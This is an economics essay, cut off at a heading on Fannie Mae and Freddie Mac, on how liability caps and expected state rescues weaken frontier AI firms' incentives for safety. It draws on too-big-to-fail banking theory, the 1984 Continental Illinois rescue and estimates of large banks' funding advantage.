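# Too-big-to-fail banks and the expected rescue of frontier AI firms

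## How a liability cap and an expected rescue limit a firm's losses

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a firm must pay for harm it causes. Even without a cap, a firm can lose much less than the harm it causes, because it runs out of money or because the state pays. Economists have studied state rescues mostly in large banks. Since the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, people have called a firm "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that they expect the state to prevent it.

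A similar expectation may now be forming around frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers think these models could contribute to disasters that cost more than their developers own, for example by helping a criminal build a biological weapon or by disabling critical infrastructure. A bill in Illinois would cap AI developers' liability. How much protection would the cap add if a developer's lenders and managers already expect the state to rescue the firm after an AI disaster?

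### What insolvency already does

A company raises money from shareholders, who own it and keep any remaining profit, and from lenders, to whom it owes fixed sums. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they put in, but nobody can take their other property to pay the company's debts. If a court awards damages larger than everything the company owns, the shareholders lose their stake, the lenders usually lose some or all of their money, and the victims divide what remains, which is less than the court awarded them.

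Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court could award. Some reserve the term for people with no assets at all, but economists have generally followed the broader usage in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). In Shavell's starting example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million.

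In a simple version of Shavell's model, *x* is what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident (which falls as *x* rises), *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Suppose the firm must pay for any harm it causes and looks only at average outcomes. If *y* is less than *h*, the firm can lose only *y* in an accident, so it minimizes *x + p(x)y*. It therefore takes too little care, and with few enough assets it takes none. It will also take up the activity too readily, because it goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds *x + p(x)y*, while the cost to society is *x + p(x)h*.

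A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's $30,000 person took out full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that other people would otherwise bear. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed studies of environmental damage and found strong evidence that firms with too little to lose take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

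For a firm near insolvency, however, safety effectively costs less than the amount spent, because victims would otherwise collect some of that money if the firm failed. In principle, this could even lead the firm to take too much care. But the saving is tiny for rare disasters, because the firm gets it only in the unlikely event that the disaster happens anyway.

Even without a liability law, insolvency is a de facto cap on a firm's losses. It protects shareholders but not lenders, who can also lose their money, and victims can recover no more than the firm owns.

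### Whom a cap protects, and whom a rescue protects

A statutory cap matters only if it is lower than what the firm could pay. A firm with $300 billion of assets gains nothing from a $400 billion cap, because it would run out of money first. Under a $20 billion cap, the same firm could pay, survive and keep servicing its debts, so the cap would protect both shareholders and lenders. Victims would lose the other $280 billion of the firm's assets, which they might otherwise have collected.

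A rescue (or bailout) is state help that moves some of a failing firm's losses to the public. The law does not settle in advance who benefits. The state may pay off the lenders and let the shareholders lose everything, or it may rescue the whole company, or it may let the company fail and compensate the victims. Trout adds less obvious forms, such as emergency services that contain the damage at public expense, and cheap loans or government contracts that help an important industry recover. A firm that would otherwise have had to pay for these things has received a subsidy, whatever the government calls it.

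Economists call it an implicit guarantee when people believe the state would cover a firm's losses or debts, though it has made no legal promise to do so. A backstop is an actual commitment to pay if the first payer cannot. A government that commits itself openly can ask for something in return, whereas an implicit guarantee costs the firm nothing and comes with no conditions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under the act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, nuclear operators jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. In exchange for a similar arrangement, an AI developer might have to accept security requirements or pay premiums.

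Free protection of this sort creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will bear part of it. When the expected help is government aid after a disaster, the literature calls this charity hazard. Most of the direct evidence concerns floods. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (Robinson, Botzen and Zhou, 2019) found that government compensation crowded out private flood insurance, whether the compensation was certain or only possible. The University of Georgia's *At-risk homeowners may forgo flood insurance* describes a study by Craig Landry and Dylan Turner in which American households that were optimistic about getting federal aid for flood damage were between 25% and 42% less likely to hold a policy.

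As in the experiment on merely possible help, the prospect of a rescue can change what a firm does even if nobody is sure the rescue will come. The comparison is limited, because a homeowner deciding about flood cover is very different from a corporate treasurer, and buying insurance is not the same as taking care. There is also some evidence from companies. Trout cites research suggesting that the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which charges insurers little for its protection, made them less careful than their counterparts in other rich countries.

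### Why a promise of no rescue is hard to believe

If the expectation of a rescue does harm, a government could announce that it will never rescue a firm, but it would have to keep that promise in a crisis, when refusing help would also do harm.

Chari and Kehoe (2013) model this in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*. In their model, bankruptcy has to be costly because the fear of it gives managers a reason to do their jobs well. A benevolent government that could bind itself would leave private contracts alone and let firms go bankrupt. But by the time a firm is failing, its managers have already worked hard or slacked off. Bankruptcy can no longer change that and would only do damage, so the government would rather prevent it. Managers and lenders can work this out beforehand, so they discount a promise not to rescue the firm.

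Economists call such a policy time inconsistent because the plan that was best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The problem arises even when a government is neither corrupt nor weak and cares only about its citizens' welfare. In disaster relief, the same problem is called the Samaritan's dilemma. According to the Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program*, politicians who want people in flood zones to insure themselves would have to commit to sending no aid, and then keep that commitment while voters watch pictures of the victims.

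Trout and colleagues apply the argument to AI, saying that a government cannot credibly disown in advance its implicit commitment to save critical parts of the economy and to relieve the public after a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Private companies with commercial interests drive AI development, and a slow or absent government response to an AI incident might do less damage than hesitation in a pandemic or a financial crisis.

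This objection challenges the premise of the whole argument, because time inconsistency arises only if standing aside looks worse than stepping in when the crisis comes. A bank run can destroy a bank within days, whereas lawsuits take years, and a developer could perhaps keep serving its customers under court protection while its creditors argued. But the objection is strongest against rescuing the firm's investors and much weaker against helping the victims, who would need relief at once. How far it holds for the firm itself depends on how many hospitals, banks and government departments would stop working if its models went offline, and that number can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

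### Why firms that fail together are likelier to be saved

Two models from the banking literature show that the number of firms in trouble also matters, and that firms can influence that number.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model two banks that can lend to two industries. If the banks lend to different industries, they will often fail at different times, and the surviving bank can buy the failed one. The regulator accepts this because the buyer knows how to run the assets and the public doesn't have to pay. If both banks have lent to the same industry and it collapses, neither can buy the other. The remaining buyers are outside investors, who would run the assets badly. The regulator compares that loss with the cost of a publicly funded bailout, and may well find the bailout cheaper.

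Each bank can foresee that the regulator may rescue it if it fails alongside others but not if it fails alone, so it has a reason to make the same loans as other banks. This leads to more crises in which many banks fail at once and the regulator cannot refuse to help.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model of a large bank and a small one, the small bank has an incentive to copy the large one, while the large bank has an incentive to be different. The large bank can profit by buying its small rival in a crisis, and its chance of a bailout does not improve if the small bank fails too. The small bank cannot profit by buying the large one, but its chance of a bailout does improve if both fail. As support, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite an earlier study which found that regional US banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks when lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

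*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, banks choose how much to borrow for short periods. Short-term borrowing lets them grow faster but leaves them short of cash if lenders refuse to renew the loans. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but lower rates affect the entire economy. Part of the resulting harm grows with the amount of refinancing the banks need. The rest, which is roughly fixed, comes from bad projects funded elsewhere at low rates and from the central bank's loss of credibility in future crises. A central bank would not accept that fixed harm to save one reckless bank, but it has little choice when most of the banking system needs rescuing.

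Each bank's best decision therefore depends on what the others are doing. A reckless bank won't be rescued if most others are cautious, but if most are reckless, a rescue is coming anyway, so a cautious bank gives up profit and gains little. Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In their model, breaking large banks into small ones achieves nothing, because the problem is the risk the banks share. They favour limiting short-term debt, starting with the firms the authorities would be most tempted to save.

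Both papers are about banks that cannot repay what they borrowed, and neither includes victims with claims for damages, so applying them to AI needs care. The first half of Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument carries over fairly easily. If one developer went bankrupt, a rival could buy its data centres and models and hire its staff, and the state would have little reason to save the company itself. That option would disappear if several developers failed together, for example because they had all borrowed heavily against the same hopes for revenue, or because a disaster at one made investors abandon the rest. The models do not show that AI firms would seek out shared risks in order to be rescued, and competitors in a young industry have plenty of other reasons to resemble one another.

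### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has $200 billion of equity (the shareholders' stake) and $100 billion of debt. Each year, its product has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which would wipe out both the equity and the debt. A precaution costing $120 million a year would halve that chance to 0.05%.

Cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.05 percentage points saves society an expected $500 million a year, more than four times what it costs. The firm's expected yearly saving is 0.05% of its own potential loss, which depends on the liability and rescue arrangement.

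| What the firm and its lenders expect | Loss that counts for the firm | Yearly saving to the firm | Buys the precaution for $120m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap and no rescue | $300bn | $150m | Yes |
| Lenders sure to be rescued, shareholders not | $200bn | $100m | No |
| Shareholders and lenders both rescued half the time | $150bn on average | $75m | No |
| A $20bn liability cap | $20bn | $10m | No |

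With no cap and no rescue, $100 million of the saving goes to shareholders, whose $200 billion is now safer. The other $50 million comes from lower interest payments. Lenders facing a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion will want an extra $100 million a year in interest, and half that once the firm has halved the risk. The firm still gains less than a third of the benefit to society, so it would turn down a $200 million precaution that was well worth having. This shortfall is the judgment-proof problem, and it arises even when nobody expects a rescue.

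If lenders are sure that the state will repay them, they stop charging for the risk. The firm's interest bill then no longer depends on how careful it is, so the $50 million disappears, and the remaining $100 million is not enough. A 50% chance that everybody is rescued halves the whole $150 million. The cap has by far the largest effect because it limits the firm's losses to $20 billion.

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

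- The firm must pay for the harm whether or not it was at fault (strict liability), and the courts hold it responsible for all of it.
- Managers know the probabilities, look only at average outcomes and act for the shareholders.
- The firm carries no liability insurance.
- A disaster without a rescue leaves the lenders with nothing.
- Lenders can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, and reprice its debt accordingly.

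The last two assumptions matter most to the result. If lenders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, they charge both the same, so the firm does not get the $50 million and refuses the precaution even without a cap or an expected rescue. That is a real possibility for software whose dangers outsiders find hard to judge. The result also depends on the lenders' priority in bankruptcy. If they shared equally with the victims, they would recover about 27 cents on the dollar, and the firm's saving would fall to about $136 million, which is still enough to justify the precaution. If they held collateral that let them collect ahead of the victims, they would recover everything, and the saving would be $100 million, just as if the state had promised to repay them. A firm's own loan contracts can therefore have part of the effect of a rescue.

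Under a negligence rule, a firm owes damages only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that this gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care removes their liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. If courts treated skipping this $120 million precaution as negligent, a firm that took it would escape liability for the whole 0.1% risk instead of half of it. Every saving in the table would double, to $300 million, $200 million, $150 million and $20 million, so the firm would buy the precaution in every case except under the cap. But the courts would have to know which precautions to demand, and they may not, because the field's safety standards are still changing.

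Insurance would make little difference at this scale. Trout estimates that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of liability cover on the commercial market. If the firm held a policy of that size and the insurer could observe the precaution, taking the precaution would save the firm another $10 million a year in premiums. That would not change the decision in any of the four cases.

### Why the terms of a rescue matter

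On these figures, the firm buys the precaution only if it has more than $240 billion to lose. If no rescue is expected, the firm would buy it without a cap but not with a $20 billion cap. If lenders already expect the state to rescue the firm, it won't buy this precaution even without a cap, and the cap instead deters it from buying cheaper ones. For example, the firm would still buy a measure costing $60 million a year under either kind of expected rescue in the table, but it would not if the cap were added.

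If shareholders and lenders were both certain of a full rescue, the firm would gain nothing from being careful. If the firm itself then had to pay damages up to the cap, its gain from being careful would rise from zero to $10 million a year. Nobody should expect a guarantee that complete, but the case shows that the effects of a cap and a rescue do not simply add together.

The threshold also allows a comparison between different rescues. If the state would save both shareholders and lenders, the firm buys the precaution only if it puts the chance of rescue at 20% or less. If the state would save only lenders, the firm buys it as long as it puts that chance at 60% or less. A fairly unlikely rescue on generous terms therefore does as much harm as a likely one on strict terms. If the precaution had cost $90 million, the firm would have bought it even if its lenders were certain to be saved,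 but not if there were an even chance that everyone would be saved. Ranking these two situations by the probability of a bailout alone would wrongly make the first look more harmful.

If the state compensates victims and then recovers what it can from the firm, shareholders and lenders have as much to lose as before, so they have the same incentive to prevent harm. But if it pays and doesn't pursue the firm, this limits the firm's losses as a liability cap would. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little sign that the companies responsible received free help, although they did depend on the government's emergency response.

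This suggests saving the firm when necessary and making sure that its owners lose everything. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's version of this policy, the regulator can discourage banks from copying one another by taking a large enough share of any bank it bails out. But owners left with almost nothing have little reason to run the rescued bank well, and may choose projects that benefit themselves but harm the bank. If that danger is serious, the regulator has to leave them a worthwhile stake, which brings back some of the moral hazard. The problem is smaller where the state can replace the managers as well as the shareholders, though it then needs someone able to run the company.

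Wiping out shareholders would not solve the problem with lenders. Lenders who expect repayment charge less interest, in this example $100 million a year less, or ten basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Cheap debt also encourages the firm to borrow more. If the firm had $100 billion of equity and $200 billion of debt, instead of the reverse, and its lenders were sure of a rescue, the precaution would be worth only $50 million a year to it. The firm pays the lower interest rate every year, even when nothing goes wrong. An implicit guarantee to lenders is therefore easier to detect than most expectations, because it should show up in the price of the firm's debt long before any rescue.

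## Continental Illinois and the cheaper borrowing of large US banks

Economists have looked for evidence of cheaper borrowing mainly among large US banks, whose bonds trade often and whose lenders have seen the government step in before. Much of those lenders' expectation of a rescue goes back to the run on Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, in May 1984.

### The run and the rescue

In the mid-1970s the managers of Continental Illinois, until then a conservative bank, set out to make it one of the country's biggest lenders to companies. *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, reports that the bank's domestic business lending grew by 180% between 1976 and 1981. By then no US bank lent more to companies. Stock analysts admired the management. But Continental had bought $1 billion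 of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982, and many of Penn Square's loans were nearly worthless. By the spring of 1984 Continental had $2.3 billion of troubled loans.

Continental Illinois was unusually exposed to a run. Illinois law kept it from building a branch network, so it had few ordinary savers. It relied instead on short-term money from companies, other banks and foreign investors, much of it in sums above the $100,000 that federal insurance covered.

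On 9 May 1984 Reuters asked Continental about rumours that it was heading for bankruptcy. The bank called the story "totally preposterous", but overseas depositors began moving their money out. C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervised Continental, took the rare step of publicly denying that the office had sought help for the bank, but this did not calm depositors. By Friday 11 May Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace lost deposits. Over the weekend 16 banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but the withdrawals continued, and American banks began taking their money out too.

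The following week the regulators announced a rescue. The FDIC and a group of commercial banks supplied $2 billion of capital, three-quarters of it from the FDIC. The Federal Reserve said it would meet any further need for cash, and 24 large banks agreed to lend more than $5.3 billion. Most controversially, the FDIC promised to protect all the bank's depositors and other general creditors, however much it owed them.

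This was meant to last until the regulators found a buyer, but after two months they had found none and deposits were still falling. In July they settled on a permanent plan, under which the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of new capital, acquired 80% of the bank and replaced its directors and top managers.

Continental's depositors and lenders lost nothing. Even its parent company's bondholders lost nothing, because their bond contracts prevented the FDIC from putting capital directly into the bank. Shareholders lost almost everything, though they could still recover something if the FDIC's losses turned out small. The FDIC's final cost was about $1.1 billion, much less than it later spent on some failed banks in Texas.

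The rescue therefore protected lenders but not shareholders. Many victims of a bank failure are depositors, who have lent the bank their money, so a promise to repay creditors helps them too. An AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had never lent the developer anything, so repaying its lenders would not help those people.

### Why the regulators did not let it fail

The regulators worried mainly about other banks. Almost 2,300 banks had money in Continental. The FDIC counted 66 that had put in more than their capital, and another 113 that had put in between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that this count overstated the danger because it ignored the insured part of each deposit and whatever the banks would have recovered from Continental's assets. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that nobody had said all these banks would fail. But they would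 probably have lost more than $1 billion between them, and a long liquidation would have frozen their money.

There was some evidence that trouble could also spread to larger banks. A week after the first rescue package, the share price of the New York bank Manufacturers Hanover fell 11% in a day on rumours of funding problems. This doesn't prove that letting Continental fail would have set off a chain of failures. But the regulators had to decide within days, and wrongly letting the bank fail looked much more harmful than rescuing it unnecessarily. Chari and Kehoe argue that authorities in this position will break a promise not to rescue.

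The FDIC had been trying to establish the opposite expectation. In 13 bank failures in 1983 and 1984, most of them in March and April 1984, it had repaid insured deposits in full but given the other creditors only part of what they were owed, based on what it expected to recover from the bank's assets. It hoped that large depositors would watch their banks' behavior more closely. Continental's rescue in May effectively ended the experiment, and depositors could see that the FDIC had imposed losses at small banks but refused to do so at a large one.

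### The eleven largest banks

Later that year, Conover testified to Congress that regulators could not close any of the 11 largest banks and pay off only the insured depositors. He would have preferred to treat large and small banks alike, but said there was no mechanism for doing so. Stewart McKinney, a congressman from Connecticut, responded that the country now had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". The FDIC considers the phrase inaccurate because Continental's owners and managers lost as much as they would have in many ordinary failures. It suggests "too big to liquidate" instead.

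The testimony was unusually useful to economists because a government official had divided banks into those with a guarantee and those without. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used it for an event study, which measures how much share prices move on a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains. Shares in the too-big-to-fail banks gained value and shares in the excluded banks lost it, by amounts that varied with each bank's size and solvency.

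Continental's shareholders had just lost nearly everything, but the owners of a protected bank gain from its cheaper borrowing every year until it fails, and banks without the guarantee have to compete at a disadvantage.

O'Hara and Shaw also found that investors reacted to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* had presented it, rather than as the Comptroller had intended it. An official can therefore help create an implicit guarantee by accident, and may not control which firms investors think it covers.

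Officials then tried to undo the expectation. E. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed "constructive ambiguity", which meant never letting any bank be certain of protection. William Seidman, who succeeded Isaac at the FDIC, later wrote that market participants knew which banks were too big to fail. In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to handle each failure at the least cost to its insurance fund. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 62% of bank failures from 1992 to 1994, up from 19% in the previous six years. But no very large bank failed in that period, and the law let regulators set the rule aside if a failure threatened the financial system.

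### How to infer a funding advantage

Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) reports that critics of the rescue said protected banks would be able to borrow more cheaply than others. This funding advantage is the amount by which an expected rescue lowers a firm's borrowing cost, compared with a similar firm that isn't expected to be rescued. It is difficult to measure because no bank has an identical counterpart that the government has committed not to rescue.

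Economists start from the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond. If lenders only wanted to cover their average losses, and a rescue always repaid them in full, then

**credit spread ≈ chance of insolvency × share lost × (1 − chance of rescue)**

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent in a given year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. With no prospect of a rescue, they would charge an extra 1%, or 100 basis points, to cover the expected loss. If they thought a rescue was 60% likely, they would charge only 40 basis points extra. The bank's funding advantage is the difference, 60 basis points.

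IMF (2014), a chapter by staff of the International Monetary Fund in its April *Global Financial Stability Report*, gives a slightly fuller version in which lenders can lose something even in a rescue. The problem is the same in both. An economist can observe the 40 basis points but not the 100, which has to come from an estimate of how likely the bank is to fail. With the share lost fixed at half, here is how much that estimate matters:

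| Estimated yearly chance of insolvency | Spread if no rescue were possible | Implied chance of rescue | Implied funding advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 40 basis points | 0% | None |
| 1% | 50 basis points | 20% | 10 basis points |
| 2% | 100 basis points | 60% | 60 basis points |
| 4% | 200 basis points | 80% | 160 basis points |

Each row describes the same bank paying the same interest. Someone who thinks the bank has a 0.8% chance of failing would conclude that lenders expect no help, while someone who thinks the chance is 4% would conclude that lenders are fairly sure of it. Large banks fail too rarely for us to tell from history alone which estimate is right. A mistake about the share lost would distort the answer in the same way. Both numbers would be even harder to estimate for an AI developer, because there is no record of such firms failing.

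The formula also leaves out the extra compensation lenders want for losses that arrive in a recession, when they can least afford them, and for bonds that are hard to sell. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a guaranteed bank may take more risk. Suppose the bank in the example responds to its guarantee by raising its chance of insolvency to 3%. It now pays 60 basis points, 40 less than an unguaranteed bank that has stayed at 2%. But without the guarantee, lenders would charge it 150 basis points for the risk it is taking, so its true advantage is 90, more than half of which would be missed by comparing the two banks' bonds.

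### Comparing large banks with smaller ones

The simplest way to estimate the advantage is to subtract the spreads that large banks pay from those that other banks pay. The IMF did this for 2003 to 2013 and found an average advantage of about 25 basis points in advanced economies. But in the United States, large banks paid more than other banks for most of the period. People who think the subsidy is negligible or negative often cite this result.

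The IMF's staff thought the comparison misleading. The large banks had issued longer-dated bonds and had borrowed more relative to their shareholders' funds, and both would push up their spreads. When the staff compared them only with US banks that had borrowed to a similar degree, they found that the large banks had an advantage. But other differences unrelated to a rescue also favour large banks. Their bonds are easier to sell, their loans may be spread over more industries and regions, and they may be cheaper to run. A raw comparison can therefore understate or overstate how much an expected rescue lowers large banks' borrowing costs.

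The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tried to adjust for as many of these differences as it could. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) estimated 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, using the bonds of US banks' parent companies. The models differed in how they measured size, capital, volatility and the ease of selling a bond. Each one compared a bank with $1 trillion in assets to an otherwise identical bank with $10 billion.

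All 42 models showed the larger bank borrowing more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, but the estimated advantage for 2008 ranged from 17 to 630 basis points. For 2013, 30 of the models showed the larger bank paying more, and the estimates ranged from 196 basis points less to 63 more.

Much of that disagreement came from how the economists defined a large bank. In models that used total assets, the $1 trillion bank paid 23 to 59 basis points more in 2013. In models that only separated banks with at least $50 billion of assets from smaller ones, it paid 161 to 196 basis points less. The small number of banks may have contributed, since only 22 of the 1,192 parent companies in the 2008 data had suitable bonds outstanding. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve complained that a $10 billion bank was too small to be a sensible comparison. GAO replied that using a bigger one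 would not change the direction or trend of the results.

Researchers can rely less on the level of spreads by measuring how much spreads rise with a bank's risk. If lenders expect a rescue, they have less reason to care how risky the bank is, so its spread should rise more slowly. In the earlier example, each extra percentage point of insolvency risk adds 50 basis points to the spread if lenders expect no rescue, but only 20 if they think a rescue is 60% likely. An advantage that lowers large banks' spreads by the same amount whatever their risk, such as bonds that are easier to sell, would not produce this pattern.

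Acharya, Anginer and their co-authors looked for this borrowing advantage in US bonds. Before regulators implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of US financial regulation, large financial firms' spreads were less sensitive to risk than those of either small financial firms or large companies outside finance. The second comparison makes the result hard to attribute to size alone. The difference between large and small financial firms was gone after 2012. In an earlier version of the work, cited by the IMF, the advantage averaged 28 basis points from 1990 to 2010 and peaked at more than 120 in 2009.

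### Comparing a bank's debt with its own shares

Other researchers compare two prices for the same bank instead of comparing large banks with smaller ones. If a rescue saves lenders but wipes out shareholders, as Continental's very nearly did, the share price should reflect the chance of insolvency but not the chance of rescue. An economist can use the level and volatility of the share price to work out what lenders should charge if no rescue were coming, then compare that with what they do charge. To measure what lenders actually charge, the IMF used credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default.

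On this method, the advantage of large banks in advanced economies averaged about 30 basis points from 2005 to 2013 and reached about 60 in 2009. For US banks, it had fallen to about 15 by 2013. Anything that makes a large bank truly safer should affect both prices and so largely cancel out. But governments protected some shareholders in 2008 and 2009, and if investors had expected that, the method understates the advantage. The method also understates the advantage if cheap borrowing has already lifted the share price, as Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh have argued.

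The same three economists also found evidence in the prices of put options, which pay out when shares fall and so insure against a crash. During the 2007–2009 crisis, insurance on an index of the whole financial sector became surprisingly cheap compared with insurance on the individual banks in it. They concluded that investors expected the government to limit losses across the sector but not at each bank. That fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument that regulators rescue banks that fail together. It also suggests that investors expected a rescue to leave shareholders with something. GAO excluded studies based on option-pricing methods from its literature review, on the ground that they assume an advantage exists and estimate only its size.

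The IMF's remaining method relies on credit rating agencies, which grade a bank both on its own strength and with the government support they expect it to receive. The staff used the usual relationship between ratings and spreads to convert the gap between the two grades into interest, and again got about 15 basis points for large US banks in 2013. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because agencies are slow to revise their views and large investors told GAO that ratings had little influence on them. Moody's, one of the three main agencies, also stopped allowing for government support of US bank holding companies that same year, so using its grades would have produced a very different estimate.

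Large banks borrow trillions, so a saving of even fifteen basis points adds up to billions of dollars a year. The IMF put the yearly benefit to the most important US banks at between $15 billion and $70 billion in 2011–12. Its staff calculated both figures from the same ratings, but the lower figure uses older estimates of how much interest a better rating saves, and the higher one uses newer estimates. The share-price method gave about $50 billion. In the euro area, where banks and governments were both in trouble, the figures ran from about $90 billion to over $300 billion.

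### Why the advantage jumps in a crisis

Nearly every method shows the advantage peaking around 2009 and then shrinking. One possible reason is that insolvency became less likely. In the formula, if the chance of a rescue stays at 60% but the chance of insolvency falls from 2% to 0.2%, as it might when a crisis passes, the funding advantage drops from 60 basis points to 6. A firm whose lenders think it very unlikely to fail will therefore show almost no funding advantage, even if they are certain the state would save it.

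Expectations of rescue can change quickly. The IMF estimates that the borrowing advantage of US investment banks rose after the authorities arranged the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, then fell to zero in the month after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Some of this movement may have other causes, because in a panic the price of a credit default swap also includes compensation for the difficulty of trading it and for the risk that the seller will fail too.

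A shrinking borrowing advantage for large banks could mean that lenders think a rescue is less likely, that they expect harsher terms if one comes, or that they think the banks are safer. GAO tried to separate these explanations by putting the 2008 level of credit risk into its models for later years. Most of the 2013 models then showed the larger bank borrowing more cheaply again, so the advantage had disappeared at least partly because banks were safer. But fewer models showed this advantage than for 2008 itself, which suggests that lenders had also become less confident of a rescue.

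Readers of GAO's study drew the conclusions that suited them. The Treasury said the results showed markets recognising that the Dodd-Frank Act had ended too big to fail as a matter of law. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014) claimed clear evidence of an advantage from 2006 to 2011 and predicted one whenever risk was high. The second claim is close to GAO's own result, but the first goes too far, since more than half the models for 2011 showed the larger bank paying more to borrow. Testimony published as American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014) called measuring the subsidy "an elusive quest". That is a fair complaint about the size of the advantage in calm times, because 42 reasonable models gave estimates spread over more than 250 basis points for a single year, but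 it is a weak argument that there was no advantage in 2008, when every model showed one.

### Did lenders stop expecting a rescue?

The best evidence that expectations changed is that banks paid more to borrow even though they had become safer. Duffie (2020) points out in *Still Too Big to Fail?* that before the crisis, large banks paid spreads of only about 10 basis points on one-year loans while carrying enormous debts. Afterwards they had much more capital to absorb losses, which should have made their borrowing cheaper still, but spreads never returned to their old lows.

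Duffie (2018), in *Prone to Fail*, attributes the low spreads before the crisis to a belief that the government would not let these firms fail. The essay also discusses another possible explanation, from the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that investors underestimated how bad things could get. If so, lenders charged too little because they thought the banks were safe, and they learned otherwise in 2008. Spreads alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but share prices can help, because shareholders who learned that banks were riskier than they had thought would mark down the shares as well.

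In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) modelled six large US banks from 2001 to 2023, using their financial statements and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Controlling for insolvency risk, they found that the banks' wholesale debt (money from professional lenders) cost about 170% more after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. They conclude that lenders now expect to lose much more if one of these banks gets into trouble. This change coincided with new rules designed to make creditors bear the losses.

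Even after the 170% increase, a rescue was still about 87% likely on average, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary of the study. Before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let one of these banks fail. Afterwards the chance rose to around 10%, and eventually to as much as 20%.

Under the formula, both findings can be true because lenders charge in proportion to the chance that no rescue comes. If that chance rises from 5% to 13%, the spread increases by 160%, which is close to the published figure. For the bank in the earlier example, which has a 2% chance of insolvency and whose lenders lose half their money if it fails without a rescue, the spread rises from 5 basis points to 13. With no chance of rescue, the spread would be 100 basis points, so the funding advantage falls from 95 basis points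 to 87, and more than nine-tenths of it remains.

These probabilities come from market prices, so they also reflect how much investors dislike losing money in a crisis and may not match anyone's actual forecast. They also depend heavily on the model. In Duffie's account of an earlier version of the same research, the chance of a rescue fell from 65% to about 20%. The chance of no rescue therefore rose from 35% to 80%, which in the simple formula makes debt about 2.3 times as expensive. The two versions roughly agree on how much more lenders charge for a given risk, but in the earlier one lenders had come to see a rescue as unlikely, while in the published one they still normally expect it. The formula suggests that the chance of a rescue is hard to determine because a researcher who assumes lenders would lose more without one needs a higher chance of rescue to explain the same spread.

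The earlier version also estimated that, before the crisis, shareholders' gains from cheap debt made up about 31% of the market value of the large US banks.

The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, has promoted the published study, quoting its judgement that lower expectations of rescue are "the simplest explanation" for the data. That reading is reasonable, though the banks have an obvious interest in it. The IMF's ratings method suggests instead that expected support rose. For a US bank already in distress, it valued that support at about 75 basis points in 2013, more than before the crisis. The increase came mainly from investment banks, two of which had become regulated bank holding companies in 2008. Berndt and her colleagues had ten more years of data and used prices that investors paid rather than the judgement of rating agencies, so their evidence for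 a decline deserves more weight. But their study still implies that a rescue is likely, and neither set of results supports the view that lenders have stopped expecting one.

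## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a guarantee the law denied

Lenders to large US banks have had to guess from past rescues whether the government would step in again. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market, instead told investors in the prospectus for each of their securities that the government did not back it. Most investors believed that it did, and the government rescued both companies in September 2008.

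### What the two companies did

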